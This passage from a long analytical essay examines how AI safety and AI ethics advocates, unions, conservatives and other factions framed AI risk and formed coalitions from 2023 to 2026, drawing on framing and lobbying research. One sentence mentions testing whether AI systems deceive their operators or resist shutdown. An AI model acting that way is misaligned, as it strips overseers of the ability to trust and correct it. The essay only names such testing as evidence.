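The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about limited attention in an experiment and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. But ministers have time for fewer issues than readers can worry about, so the two causes could still compete for official attention.

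OpenAI's language gives the charge some support. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website by July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", 7 used "ethics" in the text. Ethics-related words were more common in the company's research publications, which address specialists, appearing in 31 of 180.

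These counts show which word OpenAI prefers, but "safety" can also refer to protecting children or blocking abusive content, and a company can write about present harms without calling them ethics. Wilfley and colleagues suspect that companies choose procedural words such as "safety" and "trust" because talk of justice is more disruptive. If they are right, ethics advocates have reason to distrust the companies, but the safety advocates' warnings could still be true.

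### Agreeing on remedies

Several attempts to bring the two groups together have not required them to agree on the diagnosis. In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal scholar's term for people supporting the same rule for different reasons. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried something similar by endorsing existing proposals on legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and human oversight, including some from the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the large technology companies.

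Governments have addressed both agendas in a single measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models and directed agencies to act against discrimination and protect workers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI used in hiring and credit, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of those that pose "systemic risk".

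Both documents look more like a traded package than a shared frame. Each group got its own provisions and could ignore the rest. This counts against the strongest version of the distraction charge, since both texts address discrimination despite the attention to extreme risks. It also suggests that the two groups don't need to agree on the problem to get a law they both prefer to no law. In 2025, they needed even less agreement to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws, because those laws protected things each group valued.

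Writing a joint diagnosis has been harder. The first International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy and the environment as well as loss of control. The second edition, published in February 2026, focused on risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left less room for older concerns such as bias and privacy.

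### Frames, money and access

Competition for resources explains part of the bitterness. Gebru's research institute opened in December 2021 with 3.7 million dollars from foundations. In the same year the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth more than 600 million dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, and ethics advocates noticed the difference.

Allies also fall out over status. Google forced out Gebru and Mitchell after a dispute that began with the paper on language models, although the company said Gebru had resigned. When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk, reporters asked him about the two women. He said their concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. People who had lost their jobs over their warnings could reasonably resent that, whatever they thought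 about superintelligence.

The conflict over access was clearest at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity, saying it focused on distant risks and left out the communities and workers most affected by AI. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Ethics advocates lost a place on its agenda, though safety advocates had not necessarily asked for that.

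If resources were the main cause, the groups should fight hardest over things they cannot share and get along better where there is room for both. That is roughly what happened. They fought more over a summit, which has two days and a short guest list, than over a law, which can always have another chapter. The two groups seem to be competing for access at least as much as they are disagreeing about AI.

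The groups also disagree about remedies, for reasons that money and status don't explain. Many safety advocates favor a licensing system for the largest developers because it lets a government stop a dangerous project. An ethics advocate who thinks the problem is the power of those same developers may see licensing as a way to protect them from competitors. Similarly, publishing a powerful model for anyone to download lets outsiders inspect it, but nobody can then recall it.

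Evidence can reduce the part of the disagreement that is about facts, since tests can show whether an AI system will deceive its operators or resist being shut down. But even if a demonstration convinced everyone of the danger, the two groups could still disagree about whether to blame the system's design, the company's haste or the government that allowed it, because tests cannot show which is to blame.

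Both groups already worry about a few companies gaining too much power. That concern could become a coalition magnet, because one group can take "power" to mean control over superintelligence and the other can take it to mean control over workers and markets. The coalition would probably hold until someone drafting a law had to choose between licensing the largest companies and breaking them up.

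## How often frames change and how much they persuade

Safety and ethics advocates could unite around the danger of concentrated power only if enough people came to see AI policy in those terms. The framing of a policy debate rarely changes that much in a year or two. When Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington, they found that a new frame had gained ground in only four of them by the time they checked again.

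### Four issues out of 98

Like Riker, most framing researchers have studied one or a few issues they picked themselves, and nobody can tell from such cases how often framing fails.

To choose issues to study, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of interest groups from the reports that lobbyists file with Congress. They then asked a lobbyist at each group about the issue he or she had worked on most recently. The issues ranged from famous fights, such as the one over trade with China, to the sale of bear organs and the difference between a boat and a ship in the rules on compensation for injured workers.

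The researchers then interviewed other people involved in each issue, including opponents, congressional staff and officials, for a total of 315 interviews. Between 18 and 24 months later, they phoned one person per issue and asked whether that person's earlier main argument was still the main one and whether anybody had introduced new arguments. They also checked press coverage. They counted an issue as completely reframed if a new frame dominated the debate, and as partly reframed if a new argument had changed the debate while the old ones stayed in use.

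Three issues were partly reframed. The two sides in the debate over the Clinton administration's ban on new roads in national forests were arguing about environmental damage and access for loggers. Officials under George W. Bush added the argument that people at each site should decide. Senators debating a bankruptcy bill began to fight over whether anti-abortion groups could use bankruptcy to avoid paying damages to clinics. The debate over taxing internet purchases had been about whether this was a new tax or a way to replace revenue that cities and states were losing. Shops then argued that it was unfair to leave their online competitors untaxed.

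The only complete reframing concerned an old federal tax on telephone bills. Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish it, but the economy weakened and legislators became reluctant to give up $5 billion a year. What little discussion remained was then mostly about the lost revenue. The downturn had changed the debate in a way that hurt the companies seeking repeal.

Four issues out of 98 is about 4 percent. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent, which is still low. But this share doesn't measure how often reframing succeeds, because Berry and colleagues could not tell how often people had tried it. If lobbyists had made a serious attempt on only 20 of the issues, three successes would be a respectable 15 percent.

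Policies changed much more often than frames. Policy changed on about 30 percent of the issues, or roughly 29, during the first two years. Even if all four reframed issues were among them, at least 25 policies changed without a new frame. Berry and colleagues attribute the changes to elections, outside events and years of patient lobbying. This counts against the view that advocates must redefine an issue before they can change the policy. It counts less against the framing account as a whole, because a frame that stays the same may still determine which side people take.

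The study could not test that possibility. It measured reframing, and most of its issues were well advanced and had already been defined when the interviews began. Most of the lobbyists worked for companies and trade associations, so the findings are weaker evidence about citizen groups.

Two years is also too short to catch slow changes. Over many years, as DNA tests and other evidence cleared people on death row, American newspapers came to write about the death penalty mainly in terms of wrongful convictions. And if every issue had a 4 percent chance of being reframed in any two-year period, about a third of issues (1 − 0.96¹⁰) would be reframed at least once in 20 years. Most lobbyists could therefore spend a typical year in a stable debate even though some debates, like the one over nuclear power, are eventually reframed.

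### Why lobbyists keep the same argument

Opponents usually notice when someone tries to reframe an issue. Lobbyists on both sides of fuel economy standards for cars could describe the other side's arguments in such detail that interviewers had trouble stopping them. Groups also put work into supporting their existing arguments. Lockheed Martin's Washington office constantly gathered evidence that its C-130 transport plane was effective and worth the money, and such evidence is of little use for a different argument.

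Coalitions also make it harder for members to change their message, because groups that have agreed on what to say together may have to renegotiate before one of them can say something else. When environmental groups and car makers campaigned together for low-sulphur petrol, the environmentalists had to choose arguments that avoided their disagreements with the car makers about clean air.

A shared frame doesn't by itself show what brought allies together. The frame may have united them, or they may have made a deal first and agreed on the frame afterwards. The two cases look the same to an observer who arrives once the coalition exists. The order of events is more informative, especially if the groups used different arguments before they joined forces.

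Politics outside the coalition also discourages new frames. Lobbyists whose opponents are in power often wait for the next election. Campaigners for newborn hearing tests made the same argument for about ten years before Congress included a programme in a larger bill. Journalists distrust obvious spin and ignore many issues altogether. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many lobbyists in Washington were trying to link their causes to national security, a trade group for road-sign makers argued that better street signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack.

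Lobbyists also have reputations to protect. A congressional aide who has persuaded a legislator to adopt a lobbyist's argument does not want to hear from the lobbyist six months later that the issue is really about something else. And many lobbyists believe what they say. An environmentalist who thinks nuclear reactors are dangerous may add that they are expensive, but she will not drop the point about safety.

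Lobbyists in Brussels behave similarly. Of the 82 Christine Mahoney interviewed, 54 said they used the same arguments with everyone. The other 28, or 34 percent, adapted their arguments to the audience. Eight of these distinguished only between institutions, which Baumgartner and Mahoney explain mostly meant giving the European Parliament a simpler version of what they told specialists in the European Commission. The remaining 20, only about a quarter of those interviewed, emphasised different aspects of an issue to different people.

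One lobbyist represented small airlines that wanted more time before their market opened to competition. He made the same demand in separate meetings with Liberals and Social Democrats but gave each party a different reason. He told the Liberal members of Parliament that a free market was the goal but that young airlines needed time to adjust, and he told the Social Democrats that the airlines' employees needed the time.

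Some lobbyists used the same arguments throughout because they dealt with only one office. Others feared looking manipulative, and one business group copied its letters to every department involved to show that it had nothing to hide. Lobbyists with that fear also have a reason to tell an interviewer that their message never changes, so the true share who adapt it may be higher than 34 percent.

### One group's frame and everyone's

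A new frame spreads through the debate only if officials pick it up from one another, even when a lobbyist uses it with every audience.

For example, suppose ten officials are working on a bill about chatbots. The first raises child safety unprompted. The second raises it once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up talking about child safety. Now suppose the second official waits for two colleagues instead of one. The first official speaks, nobody follows, and the bill remains a technical matter. Nine of the ten officials are the same in both cases, and a lobbyist who spoke to each one individually would hardly notice the difference.

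Baumgartner and Mahoney use research on such chain reactions to explain why definitions can stay the same for years and then change quickly. This can happen even if people's own views change little, as long as they come to expect others to act differently. Even thorough interviews with individual lobbyists therefore cannot explain why one frame wins.

Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, compared the two levels directly. They studied 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They coded whether more than 600 companies, campaign groups, trade unions and other organisations talked in newspaper articles about matters such as safety, the economy, the environment or rights, then checked which organisations got the policy they wanted.

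An organisation's success depended on the framing of its camp, meaning everyone who took the same side on the issue. Its own frame had no significant effect. A camp need not be a coalition, because its members may never have spoken to each other. In the researchers' model, an organisation's chance of success rose from 26 percent in the least united camp to 65 percent in the most united one. In another version of the model, the chance was 63 percent if the camp's main frame came to dominate the debate and 41 percent if a different frame did.

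These are large differences, but the first compares the two extremes, so an ordinary improvement in unity would correspond to a much smaller difference. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A popular proposal with one obvious benefit is easy to defend with a single argument and easy to pass. And if ministers already favour a policy, newspapers may report their reasons so often that those reasons dominate the coverage.

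Still, the findings suggest that the Brussels lobbyists who repeat one message are sensible to do so, at least in public. They also help explain why so few of the 98 Washington issues changed. A single group can easily try out a new argument, but the argument will probably fail unless the group's allies adopt it, and they have their own commitments to the old one.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

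Most tests of messages about AI have used members of the public instead of lobbyists. The best known concerns the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British.

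Three groups of participants each read five headlines with opening paragraphs. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various kinds of harm, how likely each kind was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

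The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were among people who read about existential risk than in the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Statement rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
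| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would be serious | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one result suggested that they also distracted people from immediate harms, a drop of 0.42 in how serious people thought those harms would be. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

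This is good evidence that a reader who starts to worry about extinction does not stop worrying about bias. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also report no follow-up survey, so it is unclear whether even the increased worry about catastrophe lasted until the next day.

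### Which dangers move people to act

Campaigners want to know which topics to talk about to get people to sign petitions and call their representatives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly selected messages was the most compelling and which the least.

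Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

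This method forces people to choose, so it separates messages that would all get high marks if rated one at a time. But it only ranks the 18 messages and doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want the public to demand stricter AI policy. That gives them a reason to find out what works, but they had argued on psychological grounds against leading with extinction before they presented the test.

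Another problem is that people may not know what would persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about climate change. When the researchers showed advertisements to 350,000 people on social media, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. Focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a similar gap. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that concern with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

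Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* shows that the group sought funding to test different messages on separate groups of people and record real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. In Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act.

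Environmental harms scored highest on the trial's index of willingness to act, at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this overall figure is not enough to tell which harm persuaded them.

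In both the British and American tests, messages about extinction did poorly at recruiting the general public. The results differed more on which messages work best, partly because the American test had none about the environment. The results may also depend on the news. Anger about child safety rose sharply in the British participants' written comments during the week when people were most upset about Grok, a chatbot that had been used to make fake nude pictures of real people.

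Neither ranking shows that extinction is a poor argument to use with legislators or officials. A petition needs thousands of signatures, but a bill may need the support of only a few dozen members of parliament, who can ask experts to explain an unfamiliar danger at length.

### Messages for different parties

For a coalition that crosses party lines, a message's average appeal matters less than whether it appeals to both sides. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of British opinion about AI, surveyed 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages. Only a message against billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing populist Reform UK. These voters resemble the progressives and populists in the three-bloc example. Ed Markey had used much the same frame against the American moratorium on state AI laws.

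The result shows that such a frame is available, but the two groups of voters may still want different laws. A Green voter might want to tax the billionaires, while a Reform voter might want to stop them from censoring speech.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described only the think tank. Offices engaged 34 percent more with the stories and 28 percent more with the expert information than with the description of the think tank. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the description, 134 would have engaged with a story.

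LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that an ethical frame worked as well as an economic one, regardless of party. A great advantage of the experiment is that its subjects were real offices doing their normal work. But an office can take an interest in an email without taking a position on a bill, so the findings concern attention more than preferences.

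### From a survey answer to a group's position

Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. Lobbying is a behaviour and takes place among competing frames, so a frame that changes a survey answer may still have no effect on an organised group.

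Participants in the experiments also differ from the people who run groups. Someone who reads five headlines in an online survey may be thinking about AI risk for the first time that week. A trade association's lobbyist has probably heard all the arguments before, and often knows who funded them. Her organisation's members, donors and allies would have to accept any new position, and she may have to explain it to officials she told the opposite last year.

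Averages are misleading too. An average increase of 0.25 on a five-point scale could mean that one reader in four moved up by one point, but a group has to decide yes or no. Suppose an association with 100 members votes on whether to endorse a licensing law, and a message wins over 5 of them. If 30 members supported the law before, 35 support it now and the association still doesn't endorse it. If 48 supported it before, 53 do now and the association endorses it. The same effect on individuals can therefore change a group's decision or leave it as it was, and a survey of the public does not show how close a group is to its threshold.

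None of these experiments tested whether a message gave anyone a new goal. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about what AI could do and how bad it would be, and the message tests measured which concerns people found most compelling. The results are therefore not evidence against the view that interests are fixed.

The experiments do help predict what groups will say. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners who fear a catastrophe to talk to the public about jobs and children. Campaigners who take this advice will change their public frames but keep the same goals. Their speeches might then sound like those of people who worry only about present harms, and a researcher who counted shared arguments could mistake the similarity for agreement about the problem.

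### Why AI may be easier to frame

Frames probably have more influence over a new issue than over most of the 98 Washington issues, because the obstacles that Berry and colleagues describe take time to develop. Groups gather evidence for one argument, lobbyists become known for making it, and coalitions negotiate a common message. When an issue is new, opponents may not yet have hired anyone to work on it, and people are less certain what a policy will do.

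The emails to state legislators offer some support for this, since offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with both stories and expert information. According to *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024), economic, geopolitical and ethical frames were all prominent in the American debate, so no single definition had clearly won.

Party loyalty also limits how much frames persuade, but it has been slow to shape opinion on AI. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested frames during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Voters moved closer to the party they already supported, whichever direction the frame was meant to push them. Many voters have no party position on AI to return to. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology did not predict support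 for AI regulation. People who thought AI was very risky were more likely to support regulation, as were people who knew more about AI.

But a new technology does not need new frames. Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws talked about states' rights, children and the power of large companies, all of which Americans were arguing about long before chatbots existed. Berry and colleagues observe that advocates usually try to connect a proposal with convictions people already hold. The main choice may therefore be which existing dispute to connect AI with. Once people have made that choice, they can bring their old allies and opponents with them, and the issue may settle down much faster than one would expect for a new issue.

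Politicians may also decide whether AI becomes a partisan issue before the public does. Early AI policymaking looked bipartisan, but later events cast doubt on whether that would last. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, therefore surveyed 129 American state legislators and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If the parties do take opposite sides, new frames for AI should start to work as frames did in the Swiss referendum, mainly strengthening the loyalties people already have.

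## How coalitions on AI risk formed and shifted, 2023 to 2026

By autumn 2026, the American parties had not settled into opposite camps on AI. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described politicians finding allies in the other party and opponents in their own. Most of these alliances were little more than a year old. The warning that first drew wide political attention to AI risk was about extinction, but people had joined these alliances because of concerns about children, jobs, electricity bills or the powers of the states.

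### A sentence almost anyone could sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Philosophers, climate scientists and nuclear weapons experts also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

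The sentence names a danger but contains no blame or proposal, so a researcher who wanted to stop AI development and an executive who was speeding it up could both sign it. The signatories hardly formed a coalition, since they had not agreed on a policy to pass or block.

The statement probably did more to change beliefs than goals, and nothing suggests that anyone acquired a new goal by signing it. A minister who had thought of extinction from AI as science fiction now knew that the people building the technology took it seriously, and so had reason to reconsider the danger or at least spend time on it.

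In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The bill forced people to take a position on a specific remedy. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, recalls in *The Night Before Preemption* that safety advocates recruited legislators and allies for the bill, while an unlikely mix of opponents stayed united against it. He calls the two sides "safetyists" and "accelerationists". Both consisted largely of people who already followed AI closely, and neither had much support among voters.

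### What united the opponents of the moratorium

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws drew in people who had taken no part in that argument. Their reasons for opposing it differed widely, as Woolf shows in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass legislation to protect children from some uses of AI. The moratorium would have undone it, and her legislature would not meet again for two years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, which she called a violation of states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they shared Trump's vision of American dominance in AI but could not give up their power to protect their citizens.

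Some religious conservatives objected for a different reason. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, described it as the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Demands varied among believers. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers asked the White House for caution but said they did not want AI to slow down. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind.

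Fixed interests can easily explain most of this. Paxton wanted to keep her law and the governors wanted to keep their powers. The moratorium threatened both, so they could block it together without a trade. Greene changed her position because she found out what was in the bill. Leicht similarly writes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that child-safety groups and labour unions could easily agree to oppose a moratorium that "preempts everyone's favorite idea".

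Public attention also mattered. The moratorium passed the House when few people had noticed it and failed in the Senate after weeks of publicity, though the states' interests had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because House members were voting on the whole budget bill, while senators were voting on an amendment about the moratorium alone.

The failure of the compromise between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn is the best evidence for the framing account. The compromise offered a shorter moratorium with exemptions, which should have won over some opponents if they had cared only about particular laws. Instead, Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Bannon told the *Wall Street Journal* that night that "tech bros" could not go without regulation for a decade, although the compromise had already cut the moratorium to five years. He seems to have objected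 to giving these companies any relief at all.

But Bannon had distrusted the companies long before the moratorium, so he did not need a new goal to oppose it. Blackburn may simply have found that the deal would lose her more populist support than she had expected. Most of the 99 senators joined only once the result was clear, so their votes are weak evidence of anyone's interests. The vote is consistent with publicity uniting opponents whose objections had not changed, and there is little sign that they had come to want the same things.

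### From a warning to a demand

On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute released the next large public statement, which did propose a policy. The institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

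*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) again lists Hinton and Bengio as signatories, but no head of a leading AI company. The new signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Several evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed.

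The signatories gave very different reasons for signing. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that companies would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, saw a threat to common humanity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the signatories were asking only for adequate safety measures, not for a ban in the usual sense. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary.

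Russell and Moore could come to disagree if scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable, since that would answer Russell's objection but perhaps not Moore's. The demand works partly as a coalition magnet because the statement's wording lets them postpone that disagreement. Nobody has to decide yet who would measure scientific agreement or how much public support is enough.

The institute said it also wanted to create "common knowledge" of the growing opposition, so that people would know how many others agreed with them. This can matter even if it changes nobody's view of AI. A conservative legislator who privately worries about superintelligence may speak up once she knows that Bannon and Beck have. But the organisers overstated the agreement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll he relied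 on found that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development, and some of the rest may want a regulated race. On the more direct question, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

In March 2026 a larger group of organisations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It has 33 principles under five headings. Safety advocates got calls for an off-switch for powerful systems and a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Parents' groups got a call for safety testing of chatbots before release. Other principles concern monopolies, the protection of families and faith communities, and democratic decisions about the future of work. The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress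 of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and has long criticised the large technology companies, endorsed it alongside several organisations that campaign against extinction risk.

The 33 principles look like a package with something for everyone, and the preamble adds a shared diagnosis, which the extinction statement lacked. It describes companies in a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. People who fear unemployment and people who fear losing control of a superintelligence can both see their worry in that description and blame the same companies.

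The best evidence that drafting the declaration changed anyone comes from Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right* she describes the two-day meeting in New Orleans where she and the other participants wrote it. She had never met 97 percent of the people there, who included religious leaders, right-wing influencers and parents whose children had died after using chatbots. She had worked mainly on corporate power and workers' rights, but she left thinking about the soul and asking how she had "never fully considered" such concerns before.

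In the notation from the first section, Bracy may have added a new term to her sum, which would support the framing account. But the Future of Life Institute chose whom to invite, and she writes that the participants already shared the same values about how to govern AI. She also argues that the left needs emotional stories to win its existing campaigns on corporate power and jobs, so her interest in the soul may be partly strategic. The evidence that she added a new term would be stronger if TechEquity later spent its own time and money on a law that mattered mainly to her new allies.

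The declaration leaves the hardest choices open. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. In the accompanying survey, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Their answers show which general principles they prefer, but not whether they would accept the drawbacks of a law based on them.

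### Six factions and their quarrels

By 2026 the labels "safetyists" and "accelerationists" no longer covered everyone who mattered. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, distinguishes six groups. The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance and wants one federal law to override state laws. AI Safety and AI Ethics are the camps that had argued over extinction and present harms. AI Populists, who come from the progressive movement, think the problem is who controls AI. MAGA Populists belong to Trump's base but distrust the technology companies around him. Pragmatists work on the text of bills and mostly stay out of campaigns.

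These groups use the same words for different things. Gage explains in the September edition of *The AI Factions* that "safety" means preventing extinction for the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination for AI Ethics, and protecting children for the MAGA Populists. The Tech Right suspects that it means helping large companies capture their regulators. Two senators who both call for AI safety may therefore want very different laws. "Accountability" can likewise mean either technical tests of a model or antitrust cases and subpoenas.

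The factions are also divided internally. Within AI Safety, purists around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to shut down the development of advanced AI. Others see Anthropic, which builds advanced AI, as the best hope for developing it safely. Both camps fear a catastrophe but disagree about how to prevent it.

American unions disagree for more material reasons. Construction unions oppose a moratorium on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, because they want the jobs that come with building them. Actors and writers are fighting for consent and payment when companies train AI on their work. The fixed-interest account explains these differences well, because the same technology affects each union's members differently.

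Child-safety campaigners agree that companies should answer for harm to children, but they too disagree about remedies. Groups such as Fairplay want companies to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, sees age checks as an identity checkpoint for the internet. Another civil-liberties group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against them with the conservative organisation Americans for Prosperity. A coalition built on protecting children could therefore split over the first draft of a law.

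On the right, part of the dispute over AI is hard to describe as ordinary bargaining. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* separates practical objections, such as lost jobs and manipulative chatbots, from spiritual ones. Josh Hawley attacks "transhumanism", the use of technology to enhance human bodies and minds, as incompatible with Americanism. Such language may create new goals, but it may also connect AI with religious beliefs his audience already held.

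Many conservatives are still deciding what they want from AI policy. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls AI a rare important issue on which politicians and voters have yet to make up their minds. It also finds that the right's AI sceptics are vague about protecting workers, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable. The framing account should do best among undecided people like these.

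### Jobs, children and data centres

Much of the 2026 campaign against the AI industry barely mentioned superintelligence. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on reporting by Politico, attributes the safety camp's success to talking about jobs, children's safety and data centres instead of extinction. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle. Campaigners who feared extinction kept the same goals but campaigned on other issues, much as the message tests had recommended.

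Local ballot measures show voters' opposition to data centres most clearly. Gage counts 41 of them in ten states in November 2026, almost 20 in Ohio. The industry lost all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are easier to interpret than those of the congressional elections, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats for many reasons. A local measure covers one subject and usually has no party label.

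The 40 out of 41 figure exaggerates how united Americans are, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they expect to win. An Annenberg survey in June and July found 61 percent of voters against a data centre near their home and 14 percent in favour. According to the September guide, about three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans were opposed.

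Few of these voters needed to rethink their interests. A family living next to a proposed site can expect noise and may worry about its electricity bill, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The stakes had grown as companies built more data centres, so the fixed-interest account explains the votes well. Framing helps explain why people came to treat a local planning dispute as part of a national argument about AI.

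AI Populists made that connection deliberately. They see immediate harms both as real problems and as a way to recruit people for larger demands about wealth and power. Some hope that slowing data centre construction will create room for wider regulation, though others in the faction think data centres are the wrong issue to fight over. The ballot measures cannot settle that disagreement, because a voter who rejects a data centre may use a chatbot every day and have no opinion about testing advanced models. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two subjects.

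Opponents of data centres already disagree about the terms of restrictions. Axios reports that Governor Kathy Hochul and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez worked together to make New York the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Hochul's order lasts one year, but Gonzalez had sought three and toured the state to build support for a stronger law. Her tour included Republican areas, where small towns worried about dealing with large developers on their own.

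Conservative opponents also had to defend protesting alongside liberals. Humans First, a group with roots in the Tea Party movement, organised protests against data centres, and some liberals turned up with anti-Trump signs. Conservative outlets disavowed the group, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. Its spokesman replied that its members had supported Trump from the beginning. Bargaining theorists expect this risk to reputation when political opponents form alliances.

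### Trading state laws for federal rules

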